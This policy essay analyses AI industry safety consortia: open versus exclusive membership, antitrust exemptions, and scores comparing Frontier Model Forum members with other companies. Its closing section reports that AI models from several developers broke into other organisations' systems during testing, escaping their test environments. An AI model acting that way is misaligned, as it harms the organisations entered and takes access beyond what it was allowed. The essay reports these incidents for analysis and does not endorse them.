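The threat of expulsion works better on brokers than it would on AI companies because brokers have more to lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that following a safety standard costs a company $20 million a year, and that a company that ignores it has a one in four chance each year of being caught and expelled. Ignoring the standard saves money unless expulsion would cost more than $80 million, since a quarter of $80 million is $20 million. A large broker would lose far more than that if expulsion forced it to close. An AI company expelled from a voluntary authority could keep selling the same models, and might lose little except some goodwill.

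Even without a law like FINRA's, the authority could make staying out more expensive if its approval became commercially valuable. For example, government departments might buy only from approved developers, or insurers might charge unapproved ones more. Without such an incentive, a developer that found the standards too expensive could refuse to join, or leave. The three companies are not known to have announced a launch, a chief executive, membership rules or enforcement powers by early December.

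### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

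The accord is a voluntary pledge, not a consortium. The next table compares its signatories with the last known membership of the Forum and the October roster of the Open Secure AI Alliance.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
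| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes, through SpaceX |

Each of these eight companies is in exactly two of the three groups, so counting the safety initiatives each has joined would give them all the same score. Yet SaferAI graded Anthropic's framework far above those of xAI and Nvidia. Absence from one group is also not good evidence of carelessness. Amazon and Microsoft may have declined to sign the accord, or the White House may not have asked them.

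Nvidia and Meta signed the accord even though their chief executives had opposed the earlier plan for a joint regulator. They may have been more willing to make promises directly to the government than to accept standards written largely by three competitors. But someone still has to decide who qualifies as an outside auditor, which was supposed to be the Standards Authority's job. If the authority starts work in early 2027, all six companies should already have chosen their auditors, and the authority may have to decide afterwards whether to approve them.

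## The arguments for open and for exclusive membership

The Frontier Model Forum has six members and the Open Secure AI Alliance more than 120, so AI companies have already tried both exclusive and open membership. A large consortium can reach more of the companies whose models might do harm, but it is hard for it to ask as much of its members as a small one can. Critics also suspect that companies in a small consortium will use it against competitors.

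### The case for a small club

Companies can trust a small group with secrets more easily than a large one. Suppose each member has a 2% chance each year of leaking a confidential jailbreak. The chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six members and about 91% with 120. The 2% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent. A company that has found a weakness in its own model therefore has good reason to share it only with the smaller group.

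But recipients have different incentives. The Forum's members are direct competitors, so they have a commercial reason to exploit a weakness they hear about, which a hospital or a university doesn't. Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence because it might have helped other AI developers. A group of six competitors may therefore be less frank than a larger group of organisations that don't compete.

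A small group should also find it easier to agree on strict rules. Suppose one developer would spend at most 1% of its budget on safety testing, a second at most 2%, and so on up to a tenth at 10%. If all ten must agree on a minimum, it can't be higher than 1%, but the three most willing could agree on 8%.

However, a company's limit depends on what its competitors do. A developer might agree to spend 8% if all its rivals did too, but only 3% if seven of them spent nothing. A small club leaves more rivals outside, which makes expensive rules harder for its members to accept. An article on the legal website Lawfare also describes how each laboratory may believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. The Forum's history supports this objection. In more than three years as a small group, it has not published a common rule on when to stop development, and several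 members have weakened their own promises to pause, citing competition.

A body that admits only careful companies may also help customers identify them and give other companies a reason to become careful enough to join. But this works only if the body selects for care, and the Forum's published conditions mostly select for size. A body that is hard to join for reasons unrelated to care may mislead the public more than one that any company can join.

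### Admitting the most willing first

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom studied a similar problem among countries in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They argued that an international organisation can achieve deeper cooperation if it starts with the states that want it most and admits others later, rather than admitting every state at the outset.

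If all ten developers start together and decide by majority, the highest minimum they can agree on is 5%, which six of them will accept. If the three most willing start alone, they can set the minimum at 8%. The developer whose limit was 7% might then agree to 8% in return for the members' confidential warnings, or because its customers had begun to expect it. Others might follow for the same reasons.

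The order of entry matters only if newcomers can't easily change the early rules. If the club eventually admitted all ten and still decided by simple majority, the seven newcomers could vote the minimum back down to 5%. If lowering it took eight votes, the three founders could block the change.

The Forum has followed half of this plan. It started small and then admitted Amazon and Meta, but its founders published no strict common rule for newcomers to accept.

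Anthropic's chief executive has proposed something closer to the full plan for limiting the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He adds that these steps need not happen strictly in order. They probably couldn't be far apart in time, because a group limited to companies in democratic countries would leave out Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose models are only months behind. Its members would soon have to choose between admitting such companies, relaxing the rules and losing customers.

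### The case for open membership

A consortium has most influence over its own members, but much of the danger comes from other companies. Z.ai, for example, released a capable model that refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests. Because Z.ai isn't a member, the Forum can't ask it to explain the release at a members' meeting.

Admitting Z.ai would help only if it wanted to join and changed what it did as a result. Governments can also impose obligations on companies that belong to no consortium. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a proposal to apply the common-law duty of care to AI, which would require every provider to anticipate and reduce the harm its products might do. But an American court would still have little power over a Chinese laboratory that published its model weights online.

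Many critics are more worried that established companies will write safety rules that suit themselves, which they can do without writing anything dishonest. If a testing rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while one with $200 million pays 10%. The larger company may support the rule even if it brings no safety benefit, because it hurts smaller competitors far more.

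People raised this objection as soon as the Forum was launched. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times in July 2023 that the companies were trying to avoid regulation by claiming they could regulate themselves. She wanted governments to write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar concern about Amodei's plan, noting that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Whatever Amodei's motives, a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead.

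In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, made the most detailed case against exclusive membership. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies deciding what they are. His main example is credit rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave three agencies an official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

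The example is a good warning about secret admission criteria, but it simplifies the history. The SEC recognised several other agencies in between, and mergers brought the number back to three. The agencies were also paid by the companies whose securities they rated, a conflict of interest that more competition might not have cured. Cohere also has an interest in the argument, since it would have to bear the cost of rules written by larger competitors.

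A company's self-interest doesn't determine whether its proposal is good, because a test for biological risk could protect the public and burden Cohere at the same time. It is more useful to ask whom a proposal would burden. Amodei's plan begins with giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. That commitment is hard to explain as an attack on competitors, although Amodei also wants governments to require the same of other frontier companies. A common limit on the rate of progress deserves more suspicion, because it would restrain the companies trying to catch up.

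Open membership doesn't reliably prevent this kind of abuse. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes the electrical code that many American states and cities adopt, let anybody who joined vote at its annual meeting. In 1980 the members were about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected political lobbying. A consortium with more than a hundred voting members could face the same tactic unless it limited who could vote or what a simple majority could decide.

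Companies outside the Forum also know things its members don't. Hugging Face, for example, saw how a swarm of AI agents attacks a company when it was the target. The Forum can learn from such companies without admitting them, as it does by inviting outside experts to its biology group. But a guest can usually answer only the questions members think to ask, and has less reason to volunteer bad news if members won't share theirs.

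### Weighing strictness against breadth

Suppose ten developers each contribute one unit of risk. A strict club of three that cuts each member's risk by 60% removes more risk in total (3 × 0.6 = 1.8 units) than a loose club of nine that cuts each member's risk by 15% (9 × 0.15 = 1.35 units).

If the seven developers outside the strict club are twice as risky as the three inside, the loose club now does more good. The strict club still removes 1.8 units, while the loose club, which includes the same three and six of the riskier developers, removes (3 × 0.15) + (6 × 2 × 0.15) = 2.25 units.

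| Risk of each developer outside the strict club | Strict club of three removes | Loose club of nine removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 1.5 units | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 units | 1.8 | 2.25 |

The strict consortium is the better choice only if each company outside it is less than one and a half times as risky as a member. An effective admission condition makes this less likely, because the better it selects careful companies, the more of the risk remains outside.

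These figures also assume that membership causes the whole 60% cut. If the three companies would have reduced their risk by 40% anyway, the strict club caused only 20 percentage points of each company's cut, or 0.6 units in total. Even with ten equally risky developers, it would then do less good than the loose club, provided that the loose club caused its whole 15% cut. That is a big assumption, because a club that requires nothing of its members may not change what they do.

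Customers who dislike the strict club's safeguards may also switch to the other seven developers. If this raises each of those developers' risk by 10%, it adds 0.7 units of risk and cuts the club's net benefit from 1.8 to 1.1. A loose club would lose less this way, because its members' safeguards would be milder and only one developer would be outside it.

### Exclusion under US competition law

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements to keep a competitor out of a useful organisation. The Supreme Court considered such a case in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared their news. Its directors could easily admit a newspaper that competed with no member. But if an applicant competed with a member who objected, it needed the votes of a majority of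 the members and had to make a large payment. The bylaws also barred members from supplying news to non-members.

The Court ruled that these bylaws broke the law, even though a rejected newspaper could buy news from other agencies. The Associated Press could still restrict its membership, provided that it ignored how an applicant would affect competition with existing members.

Forty years later, the Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About a hundred office-supply shops had formed a cooperative to buy goods in bulk, and it expelled one of them without a hearing or an explanation. The expelled shop could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits. The Court declined to condemn the expulsion automatically, which it would do only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something a shop needed to compete. Otherwise,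 courts must apply the "rule of reason" and weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The Court did not treat the lack of a hearing as decisive.

If the Forum rejected Mistral for having thin safety guidelines, Mistral would probably lose a lawsuit over the decision, because the Forum doesn't seem to control anything a developer must have. Moonshot, for example, came within about three months of the leaders without being a member. Mistral would have a much better case if it could show that the members had rejected it to hold back a competitor.

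The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face a greater legal risk. If its approval became commercially valuable, a rejected company might lose much of its market. Courts would then have more reason to examine how the authority chose its members and who voted.

### Proposals for an antitrust exemption

Refusing an applicant carries legal risk, but the companies are more worried about agreements to slow down, because competitors who jointly limit what they sell look much like a cartel. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

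Even sharing warnings can worry a company's lawyers. Just Security, a website on law and national security, reports that in-house lawyers consider the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Legal review can be a greater burden for a start-up. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. Companies also have less official guidance than before. According to the Mercatus Center, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to replace them.

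Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would create two exemptions, one for sharing information or providing assistance on serious AI security risks and one for agreements to delay or limit AI. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, damage to critical infrastructure, and theft or distillation of models by companies from certain countries, including China.

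| | Sharing information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted purpose | Only to deal with the listed risks | Only to reduce the listed risks |
| Written notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required beforehand |
| Express statement that boycotts and price-fixing stay illegal | Yes | No |
| Who must prove good faith and purpose in court | The companies | The companies |

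Under the U.S. Senate bill, companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a slowdown but wouldn't have to wait for its approval. The government could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase the overall security risk. The notices would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so a small developer might not learn of a restriction that affected it until the restriction had begun.

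*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, names the Forum among the bodies through which companies could coordinate. But the bill's exemption for sharing information would apply to any organisation outside the federal government. A Forum member could therefore warn a non-member such as Hugging Face with the same protection as if it were warning a fellow member such as Microsoft. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent other uses of what they learned.

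Neither exemption seems to cover a decision to reject an applicant, because turning a company away doesn't involve sharing information or limiting the use of AI. The Forum would have to follow ordinary competition law when choosing its members. If members agreed to send warnings to every developer except one troublesome competitor, they couldn't use the information-sharing exemption to defend the boycott.

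The exemption for slowdowns is looser on this point because it doesn't say that companies may agree to limit only their own AI. If three large cloud companies agreed not to host a rival's open model because they considered it dangerous, they could argue that they were limiting its deployment to reduce a listed risk. They would have to prove that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose, which would be hard for companies that sell competing models. Congress could easily close this gap by extending the statement about boycotts to both exemptions.

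The same test of purpose could make the bill less useful against distillation than its sponsors hope, because a court might decide that protecting sales was a substantial part of a company's reason for blocking a copier. The bill would still resolve some doubts by explicitly covering systematic queries designed to copy a model.

Google, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm endorsed the bill. Amodei has written that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". OpenAI has argued that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI development, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated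 slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration thought the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors.

Outside critics also objected to the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and set out to describe how companies could hold safety talks until Washington had better leadership. But the companies' legal worries were real. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The accusation is unproven, but defending the case will cost money whether or not it is true.

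The White House Accord may have given the companies some informal reassurance about antitrust. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, thinks the Accord's approval of regular meetings on safety standards looks like "a soft antitrust waiver". She warns that the administration could also threaten antitrust enforcement against any coordination it disliked, and President Trump had threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down.

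Such approval would be a weak defence in court. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune merely because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. Private parties can sue even if the White House approves. Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign the accord, so it offers even less protection to the Forum as a whole.

Official guidance might be enough for most of what the Forum does. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, reports the views of a group of antitrust experts on agreements to slow AI. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested that the Justice Department could issue a business review letter stating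 whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. The Forum could request one letter covering both its sharing and admission rules.

The case for exempting warnings is stronger than the case for exempting slowdowns. A warning about a jailbreak does little to reduce competition, and clearer permission would help small companies, which can least afford lawyers. An agreement to slow down directly limits competition, and much of the harm could fall on customers and smaller developers. It may still be justified if the danger is great enough, but the companies that profit from the agreement shouldn't be the only ones deciding that.

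### Designs between open and closed

A consortium could have two tiers, with strict rules for full members and lighter ones for associates. In the earlier example, three full members would cut their risk by 60% and six associates by 15%. If all ten developers were equally risky, the two tiers would remove 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7 units of risk, more than either club alone. If developers outside the strict club were twice as risky as those in it, the two tiers would remove 3.6 units.

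Full members might move down to the easier tier, but even if all three did, the total would fall only to what the loose club achieves. Tiers therefore seem worth trying on these figures, although running two sets of rules costs money and a careless company might advertise associate membership as full membership. The consortium could prevent that confusion by giving the lower tier a different name.

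Admitting observers would be a smaller step than opening full membership. The Forum could let smaller developers, academics or officials attend its meetings without a vote, which would make it harder for members to write self-serving rules unnoticed. Members might respond by discussing sensitive matters elsewhere. The Forum could also end up offering observer seats as a substitute for action. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Forum thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution.

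Publishing criteria and giving reasons for refusal would directly address the problem in Gomez's credit-rating example. The Forum already publishes its criteria, but not its decisions. It could explain each refusal privately to the applicant and publish only the number of applications, admissions and refusals. This would take almost no effort and reveal no secrets. Very detailed criteria might help a careless company appear to qualify, so the Forum should remain free to ask unexpected questions.

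An independent panel could decide on admissions instead of the members. It might include former regulators and safety researchers with no stake in any AI company. This would fit the principle in the Associated Press case that members shouldn't judge an applicant by the competition it would bring. The panel could also examine evidence that an applicant would never show its competitors. But the founders would have to choose the panel fairly, and the panel couldn't make members speak freely in front of a company they distrusted. If members responded by sharing less with everyone, the consortium would become less useful, including to the newcomer.

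The Forum could avoid some of this by sending warnings to any company that needed them, while leaving a small group to write strict rules for its own conduct. Warning more companies makes leaks more likely, so the Forum could give the details of a jailbreak only to companies whose models were vulnerable and send others just a fix or a way to recognise an attack. People who find software flaws often do something similar by telling the manufacturer before they publish.

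Outsiders have little reason to object when a small group writes rules only for itself, but much more if a government then imposes those rules on them, as Gomez fears. Regulators could reduce the problem by holding their own open consultation before adopting anything the group had written. For a consortium like the Forum, the best compromise is probably to let a small group write the rules but share warnings more widely. A company such as Hugging Face could then receive a warning without qualifying as a frontier developer or committing to three years of fees.

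## Do members of AI consortia behave differently?

The case for a small, strict consortium depends on membership making companies more careful. Three research teams have graded AI companies, including most or all of the Frontier Model Forum's members, on what they do or disclose. Members scored much better than other companies in two studies and about average in the third. None of the teams set out to measure the Forum's influence, so their scores need further analysis to show whether membership made a difference.

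### Selection effects and membership effects

Suppose a consortium's members score 70 out of 100 on some measure of safety, while other companies score 40. If the members would have scored 60 without the consortium, the 30-point gap has two parts:

- a membership effect of 70 − 60 = 10 points, which the consortium caused
- a selection effect of 60 − 40 = 20 points, which would have existed anyway

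Researchers can observe the 70 and the 40, but they have to estimate the 60 from other companies or from the same company at another time, because nobody can see how a member would have behaved outside the consortium.

The simple gap between members and non-members can also hide some of a consortium's influence. The Forum publishes most of its advice, and if a non-member follows it, the gap shrinks even though the Forum has done more good. A company may also improve in order to qualify, and that improvement counts as an effect of membership even though it happens before the company joins.

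An experiment would give the best estimate of how membership changes behavior. A consortium with more qualified applicants than places could draw lots to decide who joined this year and who waited. Chance would make the two groups similar, so any large difference later would probably come from membership. The Forum has admitted two companies in three years, far too few for such an experiment.

Researchers could instead score companies before and after they join and subtract the change among similar companies that stayed out. This removes the effects of lasting differences between the groups and of industry-wide trends, but not of changes that happened only to the companies that joined, such as a new chief executive. Researchers could also compare applicants that barely qualified with those that barely failed, but the Forum doesn't publish its refusals.

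The subjects on which members do well also offer some evidence of whether membership changes their behavior, because a safety consortium should influence its members more on the subjects it works on than on others.

### The White House commitments

The most favourable evidence for the Forum comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of the 16 companies that had signed the commitments first announced in July 2023. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company publishes the results of its safety tests. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

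The Forum's six members took the top six places. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Among non-members, IBM scored highest at 53% and Apple lowest at 13%. Members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

If membership were unrelated to the scores, those six companies would take the top six places only once in 8,008 times. Members clearly differ from the other signatories, but the scores don't show why.

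The averages below come from the individual scores that Wang and colleagues published.

| Commitment | Six Forum members | Ten other companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 67% | 17% |
| Sharing information | 83% | 35% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 44% | 10% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 100% | 88% |
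| Reporting publicly on models | 81% | 54% |
| Researching risks to society | 75% | 43% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| All 30 indicators | 74% | 41% |

### How much of the gap could the Forum have caused?

Some of the gap is circular because each of the six members earned two points by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. One point was for sharing safety information with other companies, and the other was for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Three non-members earned the first point and one earned the second. Without these two indicators, members average 73% and non-members 42%, so the gap narrows to about 30 percentage points.

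The scoring of AI-generated sound and images favours non-members. A company that made no such content automatically received all four points, and seven of the eight companies that benefited were non-members. Leaving out these four indicators as well widens the gap again to about 33 points, so the two distortions nearly cancel out.

Members also signed the commitments earlier. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. But the July group was the Forum's six current members plus Inflection, so it is almost impossible to separate early signing from membership. Inflection scored only 37%, but this is weak evidence that signing early made little difference, because Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, and the company was no longer much like the other six.

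Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Some of the practices are older than the Forum. Microsoft has had a team that attacks its own AI systems since 2018, and OpenAI began paying outsiders to find security flaws in April 2023.

The members' size is a less convincing explanation, since Nvidia and Apple are also very large but scored 50% and 13%. The type of business probably matters more. Adobe and Salesforce mainly sell software for particular tasks, so they have less reason than OpenAI to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Nvidia are a fairer comparison, because all four trained general-purpose language models for others to use. They averaged 46%, which still leaves a gap of 29 points.

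Five of the 30 indicators cover matters outside the Forum's work: protecting children, privacy, AI education, public understanding of AI, and research on problems such as cancer and climate change. Members averaged 67% on these five, and non-members averaged 36%. The Forum is very unlikely to have caused this 31-point gap, which is nearly as large as the gap across all 30 indicators.

Members had a larger lead on the eight indicators for red-teaming, protecting model weights and rewarding people who report flaws. These subjects are much closer to the Forum's work. Members averaged 60% and the others 13%, a gap of 48 points. If these companies would lead by 31 points on any subject, the Forum might have caused the other 17. But companies that build the most capable models also have more reason to red-team and protect them, with or without a consortium, so the Forum's contribution could be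 much smaller.

All 16 companies also belonged to the US government's AI Safety Institute Consortium, which didn't require a safety record. Their scores ranged from Apple's 13% to OpenAI's 83%, so membership is not evidence of how well a company kept its commitments.

The study measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company might protect its model weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. No non-member earned points for protecting weights except Palantir, which received three automatically because it wasn't a frontier developer. At least one of the others probably restricted access to its models. Members may score higher partly because they are better at writing public documents about safety, which the Forum requires of applicants.

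### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that members do not do well on general transparency, which suggests that they don't simply publish more about everything. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the index's three editions. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

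The five Forum members in the study (all but Microsoft) ranked in the middle, in a group with DeepSeek and Alibaba. These seven companies averaged 36 points, compared with 41 for all 13 companies.

IBM did worse than every Forum member on the White House commitments but far better than all five on transparency. Stricter grading probably doesn't explain the difference, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both studies and the methods are similar. But the studies cover different subjects. Only about a quarter of the transparency indicators concern risks, safeguards, monitoring after release or accountability. Most of the rest concern topics such as training data, computing power and customers.

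A company can be careful about biological weapons and still hide where it got its training data, perhaps because it fears a copyright lawsuit. Wan and colleagues found that companies that sell mainly to other businesses, as IBM does, were considerably more transparent. Their customers may want to know more about what they are buying.

The researchers suggest that the Forum's members share an incentive to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to stand out as highly transparent. This would fit any large, well-known company, in a consortium or not. These incentives would also explain why members do better on the White House commitments, where a poor record would embarrass them more because they had promised publicly.

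The middling results are only weak evidence that membership has no effect on safety. The Forum requires applicants to publish guidelines on severe risks but not to reveal their data or energy use, so joining is unlikely to make a company much more open about either.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to the Forum's purpose. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Grades run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table includes the grades for current harms, which are based on factors that include safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use.

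| Company | Forum member | Overall score | Current harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D− |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | C− |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | D− |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F |

Every member in the index scored higher than every non-member. The four members averaged 2.07, a C, and the other five companies averaged 0.64. The institute didn't grade Amazon or Microsoft, which had the lowest SaferAI scores among members, so including them might have narrowed the gap.

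None of the index's 37 indicators measures consortium membership, but the grading sheets for the indicator on reporting serious incidents list the Forum's information-sharing agreement as evidence for all four members. That indicator is one of ten in one of the index's six areas, so if the experts had weighted all areas and indicators equally, it would have been worth at most 0.07 points of a company's overall score. They could have given it more weight, but even without that whole area, the letter grades in the other five leave a gap of about 1.5 points.

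Other parts of the index may put non-members at a disadvantage. One indicator measures participation in a reporting scheme run by the G7 group of rich democracies, which left out the three Chinese companies because they are not based in a G7 country. Chinese companies also tend to follow government rules and standards instead of publishing voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of the Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer. The index's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's criteria, so the members' lead there partly repeats SaferAI's earlier finding.

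Members lead non-members by less on current harms, the area closest to actual results. When the grades are converted into numbers, members average about 1 point higher on harms, compared with 1.9 points higher on both risk assessment and governance. Meta scored lower on harms than Z.ai and Alibaba. Members seem to be further ahead in procedures than in results, although the harms grades also reflect matters outside the Forum's scope, such as children's safety.

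Members also publish far more safety research. The Future of Life Institute counted 123 technical safety publications from the four members between 2023 and May 2026. The other five companies had four, all from Alibaba. But Google DeepMind, which produced 40 of the members' publications, was already doing this work when the Forum began in 2023. It published 13 that year, 11 in 2024 and nine in 2025.

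The members differ widely. The gap between Anthropic and Meta is 1.34 points, nearly as large as the gap between the average member and the average non-member. Meta also declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Mistral signed all of it and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security.

### Amazon and Meta before and after joining

Amazon and Meta are the only companies that joined the Forum after it was founded, so a before-and-after comparison is possible only for them. The transparency index suits this comparison because its second edition came out in May 2024, the month they joined, and its third covers 2025.

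| Company | Relation to the Forum | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Joined May 2024 | −2 |
| Meta | Joined May 2024 | −29 |
| Anthropic | Founder | −5 |
| Google | Founder | −6 |
| OpenAI | Founder | −14 |
| Mistral | Non-member | −37 |
| IBM | Non-member | At least +10 |

(IBM's gain is a minimum, since no company scored more than 85 in 2024.)

The two joiners, Amazon and Meta, lost 15.5 points on average, while the three founders lost about 8. Joining appears to have made Amazon and Meta less transparent when they are compared with the founders or IBM, but more transparent when they are compared with Mistral. Because the result depends on which companies are used for comparison, this method can't show much about the effect of joining.

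The researchers also rewrote the indicators for 2025, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor their models after release. A company that had earned many of its points on the old indicators could lose them without changing anything it did. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose, so some of the decline was real.

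Even a consistent result would have been weak evidence, because the table covers only seven companies. Seven companies form 21 possible pairs, so there was a 1 in 21 chance that Amazon and Meta would improve more than all the others at random.

Amazon's largest improvement may have come before it joined the Forum. It scored well below the average of 37 in October 2023 and had improved considerably by May 2024. It may have been preparing to apply, but the average for all companies also rose to 58 over those months, largely because the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, which often included new information.

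Meta's record on safety research is just as hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute counted no relevant publications in 2023, five in 2024, one in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026. Joining might have contributed to the increase in 2024, but it would not explain the drop in 2025.

The institute's grade for Meta rose from a D in its winter 2025 index to a D+ in summer 2026, about two years after Meta joined. The experts noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after it reshuffled its leadership in 2025. The new leaders are a more obvious cause than a membership that began under the old ones. There is no grade from before Meta joined, because the institute published its first index in December 2024.

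Meta's revised safety framework now covers the danger of losing control of an AI system. But at the highest danger level, Meta replaced its instruction to stop development with one to continue with safeguards.

The Seoul pledge also complicates the comparison, because Amazon and Meta made it just as they joined the Forum. Even if both companies had clearly become safer afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the pledge or membership was the cause. Researchers could compare them with non-members that made the same pledge, such as Cohere and Mistral, but those companies differ from Amazon and Meta in size and business.

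### The break-ins of 2026

The Future of Life Institute collected its evidence just before a summer of serious accidents. During 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' systems without permission, mostly while the companies were testing them. The best-known case was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. All four companies were on the Forum's last published list of members.

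These incidents rule out any strong claim that membership keeps a company's tests secure. Four of the six listed members had the same general kind of failure in cybersecurity, a subject on which the Forum has a working group. Two of the four, Anthropic and OpenAI, had the highest scores in both the White House study and the *AI Safety Index*, so good scores for policies and disclosure evidently didn't mean that a company had properly isolated its tests.

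However, the incidents don't show that members are more accident-prone than other companies. That would require knowing how often each group's models escape per test, and nobody publishes the number of tests. The invented figures below illustrate how misleading a count of published incidents could be.

| | Forum member | Non-member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests run | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of tests in which the model escapes | 1% | 4% |
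| Escapes | 10 | 8 |
| Escapes the company notices | 8 | 2 |
| Escapes the company makes public | 8 | 1 |

In this example, the member has eight times as many public incidents as the non-member, although its tests are four times safer. Members may also have more accidents because their models are more capable. A weaker model might never find the flaw that would let it escape the test environment, even if its developer had isolated the test poorly.

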